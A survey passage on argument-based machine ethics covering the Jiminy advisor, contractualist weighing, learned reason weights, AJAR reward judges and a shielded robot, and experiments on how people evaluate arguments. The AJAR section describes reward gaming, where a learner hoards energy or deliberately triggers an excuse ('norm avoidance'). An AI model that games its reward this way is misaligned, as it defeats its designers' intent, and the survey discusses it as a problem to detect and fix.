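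A more serious problem is that reasons must be generic, and although the four rules apply to anybody, the weights belong to particular people. If this smoker did not mind who knew, the privacy weight might be 1, and the assistant should then tell the partner without asking for consent. Scanlon's test depends on what anyone in the smoker's position could reasonably object to, so a weight for the position "owner of the information" would fit it better than a weight for this smoker. It would also avoid comparing one person's 3 with another's 2, when the two may use the scale differently.

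Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between their ordering of arguments and reasonable rejection is still informal. They also warn that people could manipulate the result through the preferences they report. For example, a partner who claims an autonomy weight of 4 will learn about the cigarette.

### Who gets a voice

The two systems differ in whom they include and in what each party contributes.

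| | Jiminy advisor | Contractualist framework |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | People and institutions with a stake in the machine | Individuals whom the action affects |
| Contribution | Norms | Weights for values |
| How conflicts end | A rule ranks the stakeholders | The strongest individual reason wins |
| If a conflict remains | Defaults chosen in advance | No verdict |

The choice of parties can affect the verdict as much as the method does. The speaker example has a single avatar for the human user. If the couple with the cigarette had such a speaker, this avatar would represent both the smoker's wish for privacy and the partner's wish to know. Ranking the user above or below the law would not resolve the conflict, because both arguments come from the same stakeholder.

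An earlier version of Jiminy has the same difficulty. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) describe a smart home that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room and can alert the parents, the police or nobody. The stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. The parents contribute three norms on the family's behalf, including one against calling the police once the parents know. The teenager contributes one claim, that smoking for medical purposes is not illegal, and it fails because the sensors indicate recreational use. The teenager might well have preferred that the home tell nobody, but the example includes no argument for that.

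In the speaker's case, the contractualist framework would count the manufacturer's wish to collect data only if it reflected the interests of particular people. Each person in danger would have a strong objection to the speaker failing to report the danger. None of the three stakeholders in the Jiminy example represents these people, so they depend on the user having supplied a norm about reporting dangers. If she had left it out, the program would not have recommended a report.

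Liao and colleagues define stakeholders broadly enough to include these people, but somebody still has to think of them. The framework of Marcos-Vidal and colleagues has the same problem. They state that disclosing the cigarette affects two people, and their framework has no procedure for finding a third, or for finding a relevant value that the designers left out.

It is also unclear whether the stakeholders are the people affected by an action or those affected by a principle. When Daniel telephones the care home, his call concerns only him and Ruth. But a principle that lets the robot tell relatives where residents are would affect everyone who lives there, including a resident who is hiding from her son. Since Scanlon's test applies to principles, her objection should count even though nobody has asked about her. The framework evaluates one action at a time, so a modeller could easily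 miss her objection.

### The designer's share

If the priority rules settle the dilemma, one can object that the moral judgement is the designer's and that the arguments only lead up to it. The speaker example largely supports this objection. Steps 1 and 2 leave three options, and the ranking selects one. If a rule ranked the user above both other stakeholders, the speaker would protect privacy and follow the GDPR, and would not report the danger.

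A rule that put the manufacturer first would fail to select the remaining option, to collect data and report, because the manuscript's definition is flawed. The definition ranks two arguments by comparing only the stakeholders they do not share. The GDPR argument uses norms from the law and the manufacturer, while the Collect argument uses only the manufacturer's. Collect therefore has no stakeholder left to compare, so the GDPR argument automatically ranks higher and defeats it, even if the manufacturer outranks the law.

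The designer also makes moral judgements in deciding which arguments attack which, as well as in the priority rules. Comply drops out in step 1 because Collect attacks it and it does not attack Collect. If the two attacked each other, complying with the law and reporting the danger would already be an option at that stage. Whether a conflict runs in one direction or both is a substantive question, but stakeholders cannot argue about it because Liao and colleagues assume that they all share one list of conflicts.

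The smart home in the 2019 paper ranks values instead of stakeholders, with legality highest and health lowest. One extension recommends calling the police, and its values are legality and health. The other recommends not calling them, and its values include responsibility, privacy and health. Liao and colleagues consider two standard ways to compare such sets:

- On the "democratic" principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains a value that ranks at least as high. Calling the police wins, because no other value ranks as high as legality.
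- On the "elitist" principle, one set is at least as good as another if all its values rank at least as high as some single value in the other set. Both sets contain health, the lowest value, so they tie.

Even if the stakeholders agreed on every norm and on the whole ranking of values, this technical choice would still affect whether the home has a clear instruction to call the police.

Liao and colleagues respond to the objection partly by not building in one ranking for all situations, because the parties may never agree on one. Jiminy's rules instead apply only in stated circumstances, much as rules of international private law determine which country's law governs an inheritance. This limits the scope of each rule but doesn't restrict who writes it. They say only that the source of the rules depends on the domain, and they take the rules as given.

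In their 2019 paper, Liao and colleagues suggest that the user could choose the ranking of values in a system that cannot do much harm. For other systems, they expect certification authorities to provide the ranking before the product goes on sale. They leave open how to settle the ranking, which may require another layer of argument, and how to make the procedure fair to all parties. For example, if the manufacturer and the legal system submit their norms first, a user who has seen those norms can choose others that exploit them.

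Liao and colleagues use arguments instead of having the designer settle every conflict in advance because a machine's stakeholders can change during its lifetime. When the smart home's owners sell it, the program can replace their norms with the buyers' without changing anyone else's. It also records which stakeholder supported which decision.

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues give no rules for ranking the parties, but they expect system designers usually to assign the weights, or the system to infer them from context. A designer who gives the smoker's privacy a 3 and the partner's autonomy a 2 has in effect decided the case. Weights set by the designer are harder for the smoker and the partner to manipulate, and they can be the same for everyone in a given position, as Scanlon's test requires. But the people affected no longer speak for themselves.

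The arguments add a way to find out which judgement made the difference. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which describes the Jiminy architecture, points out that argumentation can make an agent's decisions easier to explain. The speaker's owner could learn that it reported the danger because Comply defeated Privacy, which happened because the law outranks the user when there are signs of danger. She could then read the accompanying rule that she outranks the law whenever there are no such signs. Taken literally, this rule would let her norms override the laws on fraud, and a regulator who saw it would surely object.

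Neither of them could raise such an objection within the program, because only Jiminy may have norms that rank stakeholders. The designer could let the others contribute such norms too, since arguments for opposite rankings can already attack each other in the program. But a manufacturer and a regulator might each rank themselves first, and someone would then have to write a rule to decide between the two rankings.

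## Argument graphs combined with machine learning

People who cannot write down a ranking of values may still agree about what to do in particular cases. GenEth therefore learns principles from ethicists' judgements, but it describes every action as a list of numbers. More recent designs combine machine learning with argument structures, which can also show how one fact changes the force of another. The arguments may determine the verdict, shape the learner's training or limit its actions, and the consequences of a mistake in them depend on which role they play.

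### Reasons with weights

Anna still had a reason to go to Ben's when her neighbour's injury outweighed her promise. Many philosophers describe this with a pair of scales. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action and has a weight, and the heavier side determines what one ought to do. An outweighed reason stays on the scales, so several light reasons can together outweigh a heavy one. Dung's framework does not add arguments together in this way, so two defeated arguments have no more effect than one.

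*Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) represents the weighing of reasons as a graph. Besides reasons, the graph contains facts that are not reasons themselves but affect a reason's weight. An undercutter removes the weight, an attenuator reduces it, and an amplifier increases it.

In the example, a man we will call Sam visited his mother yesterday. She gave him a piece of cake and made him promise to eat it. He is now on a video call with her, with the cake in front of him and his hungry niece beside him. Sam and his niece would each enjoy the cake. The niece stole a toy from another child this morning and sincerely regrets it. When Sam's mother sees how hungry the girl is, she releases him from his promise. His only options are to eat the cake or give it to his niece.

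| Fact | Role | Default weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam promised to eat the cake | Reason for eating it | 2 | 0 |
| Sam would enjoy it | Reason for eating it | 2 | 2 |
| The niece is hungry | Reason for giving it | 3 | 3 |
| The niece would enjoy it | Reason for giving it | 2 | 2 |
| The niece stole a toy | Reason against giving it | 3 | 1 |
| She regrets the theft | Attenuates the theft | 2 | 2 |
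| Sam's mother releases him | Undercuts the promise | 3 | 3 |

Alcaraz and colleagues stipulate the default weights. The simplest of their four functions for computing the final weights is

f(δ) = u(δ) × max(0, w(δ) + A⁺ − A⁻)

where w(δ) is the default weight of consideration δ, and A⁺ and A⁻ are the total final weights of its amplifiers and attenuators. The factor u(δ) is 0 if an undercutter of δ has a positive final weight, and 1 otherwise. The calculation starts with the facts that nothing else affects and works towards the reasons, which is always possible because the graph may not contain cycles.

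Each option's score is then the sum of the reasons for it minus the sum of the reasons against it. Eating the cake scores 0 + 2 = 2, and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The options with the highest score are permissible, and if there is only one, it is required, so Sam must give his niece the cake.

The release and the regret are both necessary for this verdict:

| Facts that hold | Eating | Giving | Verdict |
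|---|---|---|---|
| Neither release nor regret | 4 | 2 | Sam must eat it |
| Release only | 2 | 2 | Either is permissible |
| Regret only | 4 | 4 | Either is permissible |
| Both | 2 | 4 | Sam must give it away |

The other three functions multiply and divide instead of adding and subtracting. Here they give the same result as the first function, since dividing the theft's weight of 3 by 1 + 2 also gives 1. In other cases the results can differ considerably. If the niece had not eaten since breakfast, an amplifier of weight 1 would raise the weight of her hunger to 4 under the first function and to 6 under the others.

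Under every function, an undercutter with a positive weight cancels its target completely, and one with a weight of 0 has no effect. If Sam's mother released him only grudgingly, attenuating the release by 2, the release would still have a positive weight and would still cancel the promise. Under the multiplying functions, attenuators cannot reduce a weight to 0, so a reluctant release always works as well as a generous one.

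### Learning the weights from judged cases

Nobody knows that a promise about cake weighs 2. Alcaraz and colleagues estimate such numbers with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. The user supplies the structure of the graph, including which facts are reasons and what they favour, and a set of cases for which the permissible actions are known. The program then proceeds as follows:

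1. It creates ten candidate lists of weights, all between 0 and 5. Every weight starts at 2.5, so the candidates are identical at first.
2. It scores each candidate by the number of cases in which those weights give the known answer.
3. It keeps the better candidates and replaces 40% of the population with offspring, each of which takes the first part of its list from one parent and the rest from another.
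4. It sets one randomly chosen weight in each new list to a random value, and returns to step 2.

After at most 100 rounds, the program returns the best list it has found.

To test the method, Alcaraz and colleagues generated large random graphs with five possible actions, and produced 500 cases from each graph by selecting some of its facts. They computed the correct answers with the true weights, then deleted the weights. The algorithm learned from 200 cases and predicted the answers to the other 300. It got about 90% right with 50 considerations in the graph, and more than 80% with 100. The 200 cases were a very small sample, since a graph of 50 reasons without modifiers or undercutters allows 2⁵⁰ different cases, more than a quadrillion.

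The next table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the later experiments. For the third column, Alcaraz and colleagues replaced the answers in 40% of the training cases with random ones. For the last column, they skipped the learning and gave every consideration a weight of 2.5.

| Function | Learned weights | Learned from noisy cases | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 90.3 | 90.6 | 62.0 |
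| Multiplicative | 92.1 | 92.6 | 69.1 |
| Mixed 1 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 72.6 |
| Mixed 2 | 94.6 | 94.2 | 72.5 |

The last column shows the accuracy from the structure alone. Sam, for example, should still give the cake away if every weight is 2.5. Alcaraz and colleagues attribute 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy to good weights, but learning added 22 to 28. Their figure is roughly the gap between the last column and a perfect score.

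They also suspect that the additive function suits moral learning poorly, since it did worst on its own data. However, when they trained it on cases generated by the other functions, it was about as accurate as those functions, at 94% to 95%. The additive function's cases seem to be harder, and the differences in accuracy are small compared with the variation between runs. The additive function's cases came from exact weights, so some list of weights would have decided all of them correctly, but the algorithm did not find one.

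The algorithm's robustness to random noise does not mean it can handle human error. Random answers do not favour any particular weights, so the true weights still fit the cases best, but human judges make systematic mistakes. If a panel of uncles consistently undervalued the hunger of nieces, the algorithm would learn too low a weight for hunger, and more cases from the same panel would reinforce the error.

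The experiments show that the algorithm can approximate a weighing model's verdicts when the structure of the graph is known. No person judged any of the cases, so the experiments do not test whether human moral judgements fit such a model. Alcaraz and colleagues state that their framework is not ready for real use, and suggest that ethicists could supply the structure. Judging by the accuracy with equal weights, the structure accounts for most of the algorithm's success in reproducing the verdicts. Supplying it includes deciding that the niece's theft is a reason against feeding her.

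A single scale also does not handle heroism well. Suppose a passer-by can save a child from a burning building and be severely burned, keep a promise to meet a friend at a café, or stand and watch. If only sums count, saving the child is either required or forbidden, unless its score equals that of another option. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalises the philosopher Chris Tucker's solution, which gives each reason two weights. Justifying weight helps make an option permissible, and requiring weight helps make its rivals impermissible. An option is permissible if, when it is compared with each rival, its justifying weight is at least as great as the rival's requiring weight.

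| Contest | First option may be chosen | Second option may be chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Café against watching | Yes (25 against 0) | No (0 against 25) |
| Café against saving | Yes (525 against 100) | Yes (100 against 25) |
| Saving against watching | Yes (100 against 0) | Yes (500 against 100) |

Avoiding burns has a justifying weight of 500 and no requiring weight, so it permits the passer-by to stay out but doesn't forbid him to go in. Watching loses to meeting his friend at the café, because he could keep that promise without getting burned. He may therefore save the child or meet his friend, but he may not stand and watch. A learning algorithm would have to estimate at least twice as many weights under this model, and Yu and colleagues also let a reason's weights vary from one contest to the next.

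### Judging agents for a smart grid

In reinforcement learning, the learner tries actions, receives a number after each one (the reward) and gradually comes to prefer the actions that bring higher rewards. It does not need a list of correct answers. Programmers usually compute the reward with a formula, but *AJAR* (2023), short for "argumentation-based judging agents", uses argument graphs instead. It applies the method to a smart grid, an electricity network in which buildings can store and exchange energy as well as consume it. The most detailed account is Rémy Chaput's thesis chapter *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, which credits Benoît Alcaraz and Christopher Leturc with work on the argumentation.

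A separate program, the judge, represents each moral value. Its graph contains arguments that the learner acted well by that value (pros), arguments that it acted badly (cons), and neutral arguments whose only role is to attack others. After every action, the judge does three things:

1. It switches off each argument whose condition is false in the current situation, and deletes the attacks to and from it. If a building has consumed 27% more than the average, for example, the arguments "10% more" and "20% more" stay on, while "30% more" is switched off.
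2. It computes the grounded extension of the remaining graph.
3. It counts the pros and cons in the extension and converts the counts into a number.

A final function combines the numbers from all the judges into one reward. MAPEC also ties arguments to contexts, but its calculus does not determine when a context applies. In AJAR, each argument has a condition that a program can check.

*Argumentation graphs*, an appendix to the thesis, shows how the judge for affordability assesses a building that has bought a lot of energy, is very comfortable and still has a positive balance. The building has not consumed too much from the grid, so the arguments about over-consumption are inactive. The arguments against buying energy are active, but "good comfort" and "positive payoff" attack them, and no active argument attacks those two. The grounded extension therefore excludes the arguments against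 buying. If the building had also over-consumed, one of the inactive arguments would become active and attack "good comfort", which would then no longer defeat the arguments against buying.

The extension contains two of the graph's three pros and none of its cons. Chaput proposes five ways to turn such counts into a single number. In the table, p and c are the numbers of accepted pros and cons, P and C are the total numbers of pros and cons in the full graph, and m is the largest value of p + c so far.

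| Name | Formula | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | p / (p + c), or ½ if both are 0 | 1 |
| Difference | p/P − c/C | 0.67 |
| Gradual | ½ + p/2P − c/2C | 0.83 |
| Offset | The smaller of 1 and (1 + p) / (1 + c) | 1 |
| Ratio | (p² − c²) / m | 2, if m is 2 |

The reward should rise when the learner's behaviour improves. With the simple formula it often doesn't, since three pros without cons give the same reward as four. The arguments cause a similar problem because their conditions are thresholds. If the only relevant argument applies to buildings that consume over 10% more than the average, a building that cuts its excess from 20% to 12% gets the same reward as before. Setting thresholds closer together helps, as do the weighted arguments that Chaput suggests for later work.

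Each value has its own graph, and arguments in different graphs cannot attack each other, so no argument can settle a disagreement between the judges. Keeping the graphs separate makes it easy to add or remove a value. But conflicts between values, which Bench-Capon's audiences resolve by ranking the values, have to be handled by combining scores arithmetically. Suppose a building scores 1 for inclusiveness and 0.2 for environmental sustainability. Its average is 0.6, the same as that of a building that scores 0.6 on both. Taking the minimum, 0.2, makes the learner work on its lowest-scoring value, but if a badly designed graph never awards more than 0.2, the learner gets no information about the other values.

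Chaput's remedy is to pick one judge's score at random as the reward, with each score's probability proportional to its distance from 1. With scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the lowest has a 75% chance of being picked. The formula divides by zero when every judge gives a perfect score, so a program needs a separate rule for that case.

### What the smart-grid experiments found

The smaller simulated grid had 20 households, five offices and a school, and the larger one had 80 households, 20 offices and a school. The four judges represented affordability, inclusiveness (roughly equal comfort for everyone), sustainability and security of supply. In some runs, all four judges were active throughout. In others, only the affordability judge was active at first, and the rest joined at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000. In the remaining runs, all four were active at first and three dropped out at those steps.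 Chaput ran each scenario ten times with two learning algorithms.

Every combination of formulas scored above 0.9, including those in which the values changed during the run. The score is the average reward at the end, which measures how well the buildings satisfied the judges. These scores are evidence that a learner can use rewards made from argument graphs. They do not establish that the buildings shared energy fairly by any standard outside the graphs, nor do they describe what the buildings did. Chaput presents the work as a proof of concept and deliberately leaves out comparisons with other learning methods.

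The scores are also a poor guide to which formula is best. The simple, gradual and offset formulas scored slightly higher, but the formulas use different scales. The offset formula gives 1 whenever there are at least as many pros as cons. The gradual formula halves the difference formula's score and adds ½, so behaviour that scores 0.8 on the difference formula scores 0.9 on the gradual one.

Argument graphs make one kind of reward gaming easier to fix. Suppose a building learns to hoard energy in one hour so that it can be rewarded for giving it away in the next. The designer can add an argument that attacks "has given energy" and is active only if the building hoarded energy in the previous hour. A record of which arguments were active would also reveal the pattern, whereas a sequence of rewards such as 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 would only suggest that something was wrong.

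The conditions on arguments give a learner another way to cheat. One of Chaput's examples excuses a building that consumes more than average if it has been short of energy for some time. A learner might run short on purpose so that the excuse applies. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz's thesis, calls this "norm avoidance" and relates it to reward hacking, in which a learner earns high rewards in a way its designers did not intend. Argument graphs are particularly vulnerable to norm avoidance because the learner may be able to bring about the conditions for any exception a modeller adds.

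Alcaraz's thesis also changes how moral judgments affect the learner. Its restatement of AJAR adds the reward for the agent's ordinary task to the judges' numbers, so enough success at the task could make up for a violation. A newer architecture, π-NoCCHIO, builds on a learner designed by Neufeld that separately estimates the reward each action will bring and the violations it will lead to. Neufeld's learner discards the actions with too many expected violations, then takes the most rewarding of the rest. If every action has too many, it considers only those with the fewest. In π-NoCCHIO, the avatars of the Jiminy advisor argue about which norms apply, and an algorithm extracts some of their arguments from data so that a modeller does not have to write them all.

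### Rules that restrict the learner

Rewards encourage good behaviour but do not guarantee it. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposed giving a reinforcement learner a separate module that derives obligations from reasons and blocks any action that would violate them. Dargasz (2025) built and tested a version of this design in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*.

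Her robot has to deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge. People walk over the bridge, and the robot may knock them into the river if it collides with them. People may also fall in by themselves, and will drown unless the robot pulls them out. The module can learn two rules, which follow the philosopher John Horty's theory of reasons as defaults:

- δ₁: if someone is on the bridge, do not push anyone in.
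- δ₂: if someone is in the water, rescue them.

Each rule holds unless a conflicting rule of higher priority applies, much like the defeasible rules of ASPIC+. The first obligation is a constraint, which usually leaves the robot several actions to choose from. The second is a goal, and a neural network trained to rescue people chooses the steps towards it. The training reward for a rescue can simply be 1, since the rules' priority, not the size of the rewards, settles conflicts between obligations.

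At every step, the module finds the rules that apply and works out which actions comply with each. Two obligations conflict if no action complies with both. The module then looks for a "proper scenario", a set of rules that an ideal reasoner could accept together, which plays the role of an extension. If the accepted rules include a goal, the robot takes the step its network recommends. If they contain only constraints, the module acts as a filter, which engineers call a shield, removing the unsafe actions so that the robot chooses whichever of the others best serves its delivery.

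Suppose the robot stands beside someone on the bridge while another person is in the water. The robot can rescue the person in the water only by stepping down, which would cause a collision.

| Obligation | Actions that comply |
|---|---|
| Do not push anyone in | Left, right, up, pull out, wait |
| Rescue the person in the water | Down |

The two sets have nothing in common, so the obligations conflict. Without a priority between the rules, there are two proper scenarios, like Anna's two preferred extensions. The robot picks one at random. If it picks the one with δ₁, the shield removes "down", and the robot moves left because that brings it closer to its destination.

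A "moral judge", which may be a person or a program, then corrects the robot by naming the obligation it neglected and the reason for it, such as "rescue, because someone is in the water". The robot adds this rule if it does not have it yet, and ranks it above every rule it has just acted on. From then on δ₂ outranks δ₁, and in the same situation the robot will step down and push one person into the river to save another. Dargasz considers this arguably sound reasoning. Many people would object to it, but a judge who disagreed could teach the robot the opposite order.

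The definition of compliance makes such dilemmas more common than they need to be, because a rescue duty permits only the step that the rescue network selects. Suppose there is a second, empty bridge nearby that would take the robot slightly longer to cross, and the person in the water could wait that long. The robot could then fulfil both obligations. But if the network has learned only to reach people quickly, it still selects the occupied bridge. The module finds no action that satisfies both rules, and a robot that ranks rescue first pushes somebody into the water unnecessarily. Compliance should include every step from which a timely rescue remains possible.

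The feedback can also change the ranking of reasons in ways the judge does not intend. If the robot had acted on δ₁ together with an unrelated rule about not blocking a doorway, the correction would rank the duty to rescue above that rule too. If the robot had already accepted its duty to rescue, but moved the wrong way because its network was badly trained, the same feedback would rank δ₂ above itself. Reordering the reasons cannot correct this error, because the fault is in the network.

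Dargasz tested the robot in simulated grids with one to three bridges and up to four people walking about. The experimenter can set where people may fall in, how likely they are to fall, how likely a collision is to push them off, and whether they drown after a fixed time or at random. In initial tests, the robot learned its rules and their order from feedback and then followed them. Dargasz also compared it with a learner that receives separate rewards for delivery and for moral conduct, combined so that the best behaviour is also ethical. She calls the results promising but reports that the experiments exposed limitations in both the architecture and the program. The moral judge was a set of programmed rules, so the robot has yet to learn from people, who may contradict one another or give the wrong reason for a correct verdict.

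The shield depends on the robot's estimate of which actions are safe. It also applies the order of the rules without considering consequences or their probabilities. A robot that has learned to put rescue first will do so even if the person in the water will almost certainly drown anyway and the one on the bridge cannot swim. Dargasz discusses this objection and suggests using expected outcomes to set priorities in future versions.

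### Where the arguments act

| | Weighted reasons | AJAR | Reason-based architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People supply | The graph's structure and judged cases | The graphs and the rule for combining judges | Feedback with reasons, and the types of obligation |
| The program learns | Weights | Behaviour | Rules, their order and how to carry them out |
| The program evaluates reasons | At each decision | After each action in training | Before each action |
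| They determine | The verdict | The reward | The permitted actions |

Suppose the care home's trustees decide on Monday that the robot may tell relatives where a resident is if she has gone to hospital. In a graph of weighted reasons, the new fact can undercut the reason for silence, so the robot's verdict already reflects it if Daniel calls on Tuesday when Ruth is in hospital. The same holds for a reason-based robot once it has the rule. A robot trained with AJAR no longer uses the arguments when someone calls, so even if its designers change the graph on Monday, it will keep refusing to tell relatives until further training changes its behaviour.

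If Daniel asks why the robot would not tell him, a robot built on either of the first two designs can cite the reasons that produced the refusal. With AJAR, it can cite the arguments that earned similar refusals a high reward in the past, which is useful to a designer but does not show what led the robot to refuse this time. *Vers l'explication du comportement d'agents IA éthiquement alignés* (Chaput, 2026) presents a project for 2026 and 2027 that will use argumentation both to build reward functions and to explain them, including for designers who are not experts in artificial intelligence.

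Judging behaviour afterwards does let the judge use facts that the agent lacked when it acted. A robot that reasons before it acts can use only what it knows at that moment, and at 15:04 the care robot did not know whether Ruth had fallen or the sprinklers had set off her wristband. A judge that marks the robot's decision during training can wait until someone has checked the garden. Similarly, AJAR's judges compare each building with all the others, although no building has access to its neighbours' consumption. The learner may therefore pick up habits that suit facts it cannot observe, provided those facts tend to correlate with something it can observe.

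## Do stated arguments govern moral verdicts? Experiments on people and language models

A robot trained with AJAR can give Daniel a sound argument for keeping Ruth's location private even if it did not use that argument in deciding to refuse. People may also explain their moral judgements with arguments they did not use to reach them. Evidence about whether argument models describe how people and machines reach their verdicts does not settle whether those models are a good standard for justifying the verdicts. If a nurse runs to the garden on a hunch and works out her reasons on the stairs, the reasons did not cause her decision, but they may still justify it.

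### Defeat and partial recovery

The most basic prediction of Dung's semantics is reinstatement, in which a third argument restores the first by defeating its attacker. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested it on twenty people whom they approached in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. Each person read six sets of three arguments, such as this one:

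- A: There is no electricity in the house, so all the lights are off.
- B: There is a working generator in the house, so there is electricity.
- C: The generator's fuel tank is empty, so it is not working.

The participants saw A alone, then A with B, then all three. Each time they rated A's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). Their average rating was 5.9 for A alone, 4.0 after B and 5.2 after C, so C restored 1.2 of the 1.9 points that B had removed. Dung's semantics predict the direction of both changes but cannot represent a partial recovery, because they accept an argument whose only attacker has been defeated just as fully as one with no attackers.

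Rahwan and colleagues suggest that hearing one objection, even a refuted one, makes people think of others. A simpler explanation is that C left people unsure about B, which gave them some reason to be less sure of A. When Rahwan and colleagues checked their materials, eighteen other people rated the conclusion of B, and C lowered their average confidence only from 5.1 to 4.1, close to the point on the scale that means "as false as true".

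A second experiment, with 47 people, added floating reinstatement, in which two arguments attack B but also attack each other. Suppose Ruth's wristband signals a fall in the garden. A nurse says that Ruth is playing cards in the lounge, and the cook says that she is asleep upstairs. They cannot both be right, but if either is, Ruth is not lying in the garden. Grounded semantics accept none of the arguments, because the two reports attack each other. Preferred semantics accept the robot's argument for privacy, because each extension contains one of the reports, and either report defends it.

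Floating reinstatement restored participants' confidence about as well as simple reinstatement did, although a small difference could have gone undetected in a sample this size. This result favours preferred semantics. AJAR and the contractualist framework both compute grounded extensions, so they would reach the more cautious result in a case with this structure.

The content of the arguments may matter as well as their structure. In one set of arguments, somebody saw Stephen at the scene of a crime, but one alibi has him at dinner with his family at the time and another has him watching football in a stadium with his friends. On the graph, the two alibis together restore his innocence, but a juror who heard both from Stephen would probably trust him less.

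### Which attacks people see

Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, doubted that people read these arguments as Rahwan and colleagues had intended. They showed the arguments to 27 students and 14 researchers in formal argumentation. Most participants took the attacks that were meant to be one-way as mutual, and only 17% of the students and 44% of the researchers recognised them as one-way.

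A assumes that there is no electricity and B concludes that there is, so without further information each counts against the other. If A and B attack each other, and so do B and C, the preferred extensions are {A, C} and {B}. A belongs to only one of them, so its status is undecided, as it was before anyone mentioned the fuel tank. Yet confidence in A rose by 1.2 points. On this reading, neither grounded nor preferred semantics predicts any recovery, but a system that counts or weighs the arguments on each side could explain it.

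For their main experiment, Cramer and Guillaume tested 130 students at the University of Luxembourg, using arguments whose attacks most people in the pilots had read as intended. Each student judged one set of arguments, discussed it in a group of three to five, and then gave a final judgement of accept, reject or undecided on each argument. In one set, about science, an encyclopaedia states that amylase is an enzyme, a later article denies it, and two subsequent studies correct the article but disagree about whether the enzyme is active.

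They also used a framework in which three arguments attack one another in a ring, all three attack B, and B attacks A. Grounded and preferred semantics leave every argument in it undecided. CF2, a less familiar semantics, first divides the framework into components in which every argument can reach every other by following attacks. Taking the components in turn, it picks a largest possible conflict-free set from each and removes any arguments that set attacks in other components. It can pick any one of the three arguments in the ring, and whichever it picks defeats B, so CF2 accepts A.

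In *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (2019), Cramer and Guillaume then tested 61 students on twelve frameworks of three to eight arguments. The students were looking for treasure on an imaginary island, and in every attack one islander said that another was not trustworthy. The table gives the percentage of judgements that each semantics predicted correctly.

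| Experiment | Grounded | Preferred | CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, floating reinstatement, science | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2018, floating reinstatement, calculation | 2.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| 2018, floating reinstatement, news | 27.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| 2018, ring of three, science | 12 | 12 | 56 |
| 2019, treasure island | 75.0 | 68.4 | 75.5 |

The percentages are not comparable between the two years, because the 2018 rows include only arguments on which the semantics disagree, whereas the last row includes all sixty arguments. But the order also changed, with grounded semantics doing far worse than preferred semantics in 2018 and significantly better in 2019. Cramer and Guillaume found that some of the treasure hunters used a simple strategy, which grounded semantics predicts very well, while others used a more demanding one, which CF2 mostly predicts, so there may be no single semantics that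 describes how people reason.

The 2018 results are also less certain than their significance levels suggest, because students who have just agreed on an answer in a group discussion do not give independent answers. The 25 students who judged the ring of three came from only five groups.

None of this material concerned morality. Rahwan and colleagues used batteries, phone bills and rabbits. Their closest example to a moral question was whether Stephen was guilty, which is a matter of fact. Cramer and Guillaume used enzymes, calculating tools, buried treasure and news reports, including one that Donald Trump had shot a lion. They also told participants to accept an argument, or trust an islander, unless they had a reason not to, so the experiments test how well people apply that rule more than whether they would adopt it.

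Moral disputes also often have a different structure. Distrusting an islander removes the reason to dig where he says, whereas Anna still has a reason to keep her promise, but the neighbour's injury outweighs it. People who are good at the first kind of reasoning might still disagree about the second because they rank the reasons differently.

### Hidden arguments and degrees of belief

In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, Polberg and Hunter (2017) let participants decide for themselves how the arguments were related. Participants read dialogues in five stages. At each stage, they said how much they agreed with each statement and why, and which statements they thought supported or attacked others.

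The participants often saw different relations from the ones Polberg and Hunter intended, and some knew that two statements were connected but weren't sure how. They also saw positive relations that Dung's notion of defence does not account for. This is evidence for adding a support relation, though it does not show which competing definition of support is right.

People also expressed more than three degrees of agreement. Polberg and Hunter give the example of a mother who does not want her eight-year-old to spend the night at a friend's house. She would object far more strongly to the girl going alone to a heavy metal concert, but the label "reject" does not distinguish between the two objections. They therefore recommend models that assign probabilities to both the arguments and the structure of the framework. They call their experiment exploratory and its results indicative.

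Any argument model is also hard to test because participants relied on personal knowledge that they did not always disclose, and new, correct information did not always change their beliefs. Someone who rejects a verdict may be reasoning well from a framework that contains an argument the modeller has never heard. But if modellers may add hidden arguments afterwards, any answer will fit the theory. They can avoid this problem by asking people for their framework first and then comparing it with their verdicts. Cramer and Guillaume did this in 2018 by having the students draw the attacks before judging the arguments. *Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume et al., 2022), which appears to describe the same 130 people, reports that the attacks participants drew mostly matched the theory.

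### Verdicts without reasons

In *Moral dumbfounding* (2000), Björklund, Haidt and Murphy report the best-known evidence that moral verdicts do not depend on arguments. They interviewed 31 University of Virginia students about a story in which Julie and Mark, a college-age brother and sister, have sex once, using two forms of contraception. Both enjoy it, and they keep it a secret that brings them closer. When students objected that the couple might have a child with a genetic disorder or damage their relationship, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled this out. Many ended up saying they knew it was wrong but could not explain why.

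At the start, 20% of the students thought that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did. The other 68% became the usual estimate of how common moral dumbfounding is, where people are puzzled and have no reasons to support their moral judgement but stubbornly keep it. Jonathan Haidt's explanation is that people feel a flash of revulsion, judge at once, and look for reasons afterwards. But arguments had some effect, since about one in seven of those who disapproved at first had changed their minds by the end.

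Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, replied that the students had reasons all along and did not believe the story. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable its assurances were, from 0 to 100. The students believed that Julie and Mark would keep their secret (83), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nobody would suffer bad consequences (20). Every student rated at least one assurance below 40.

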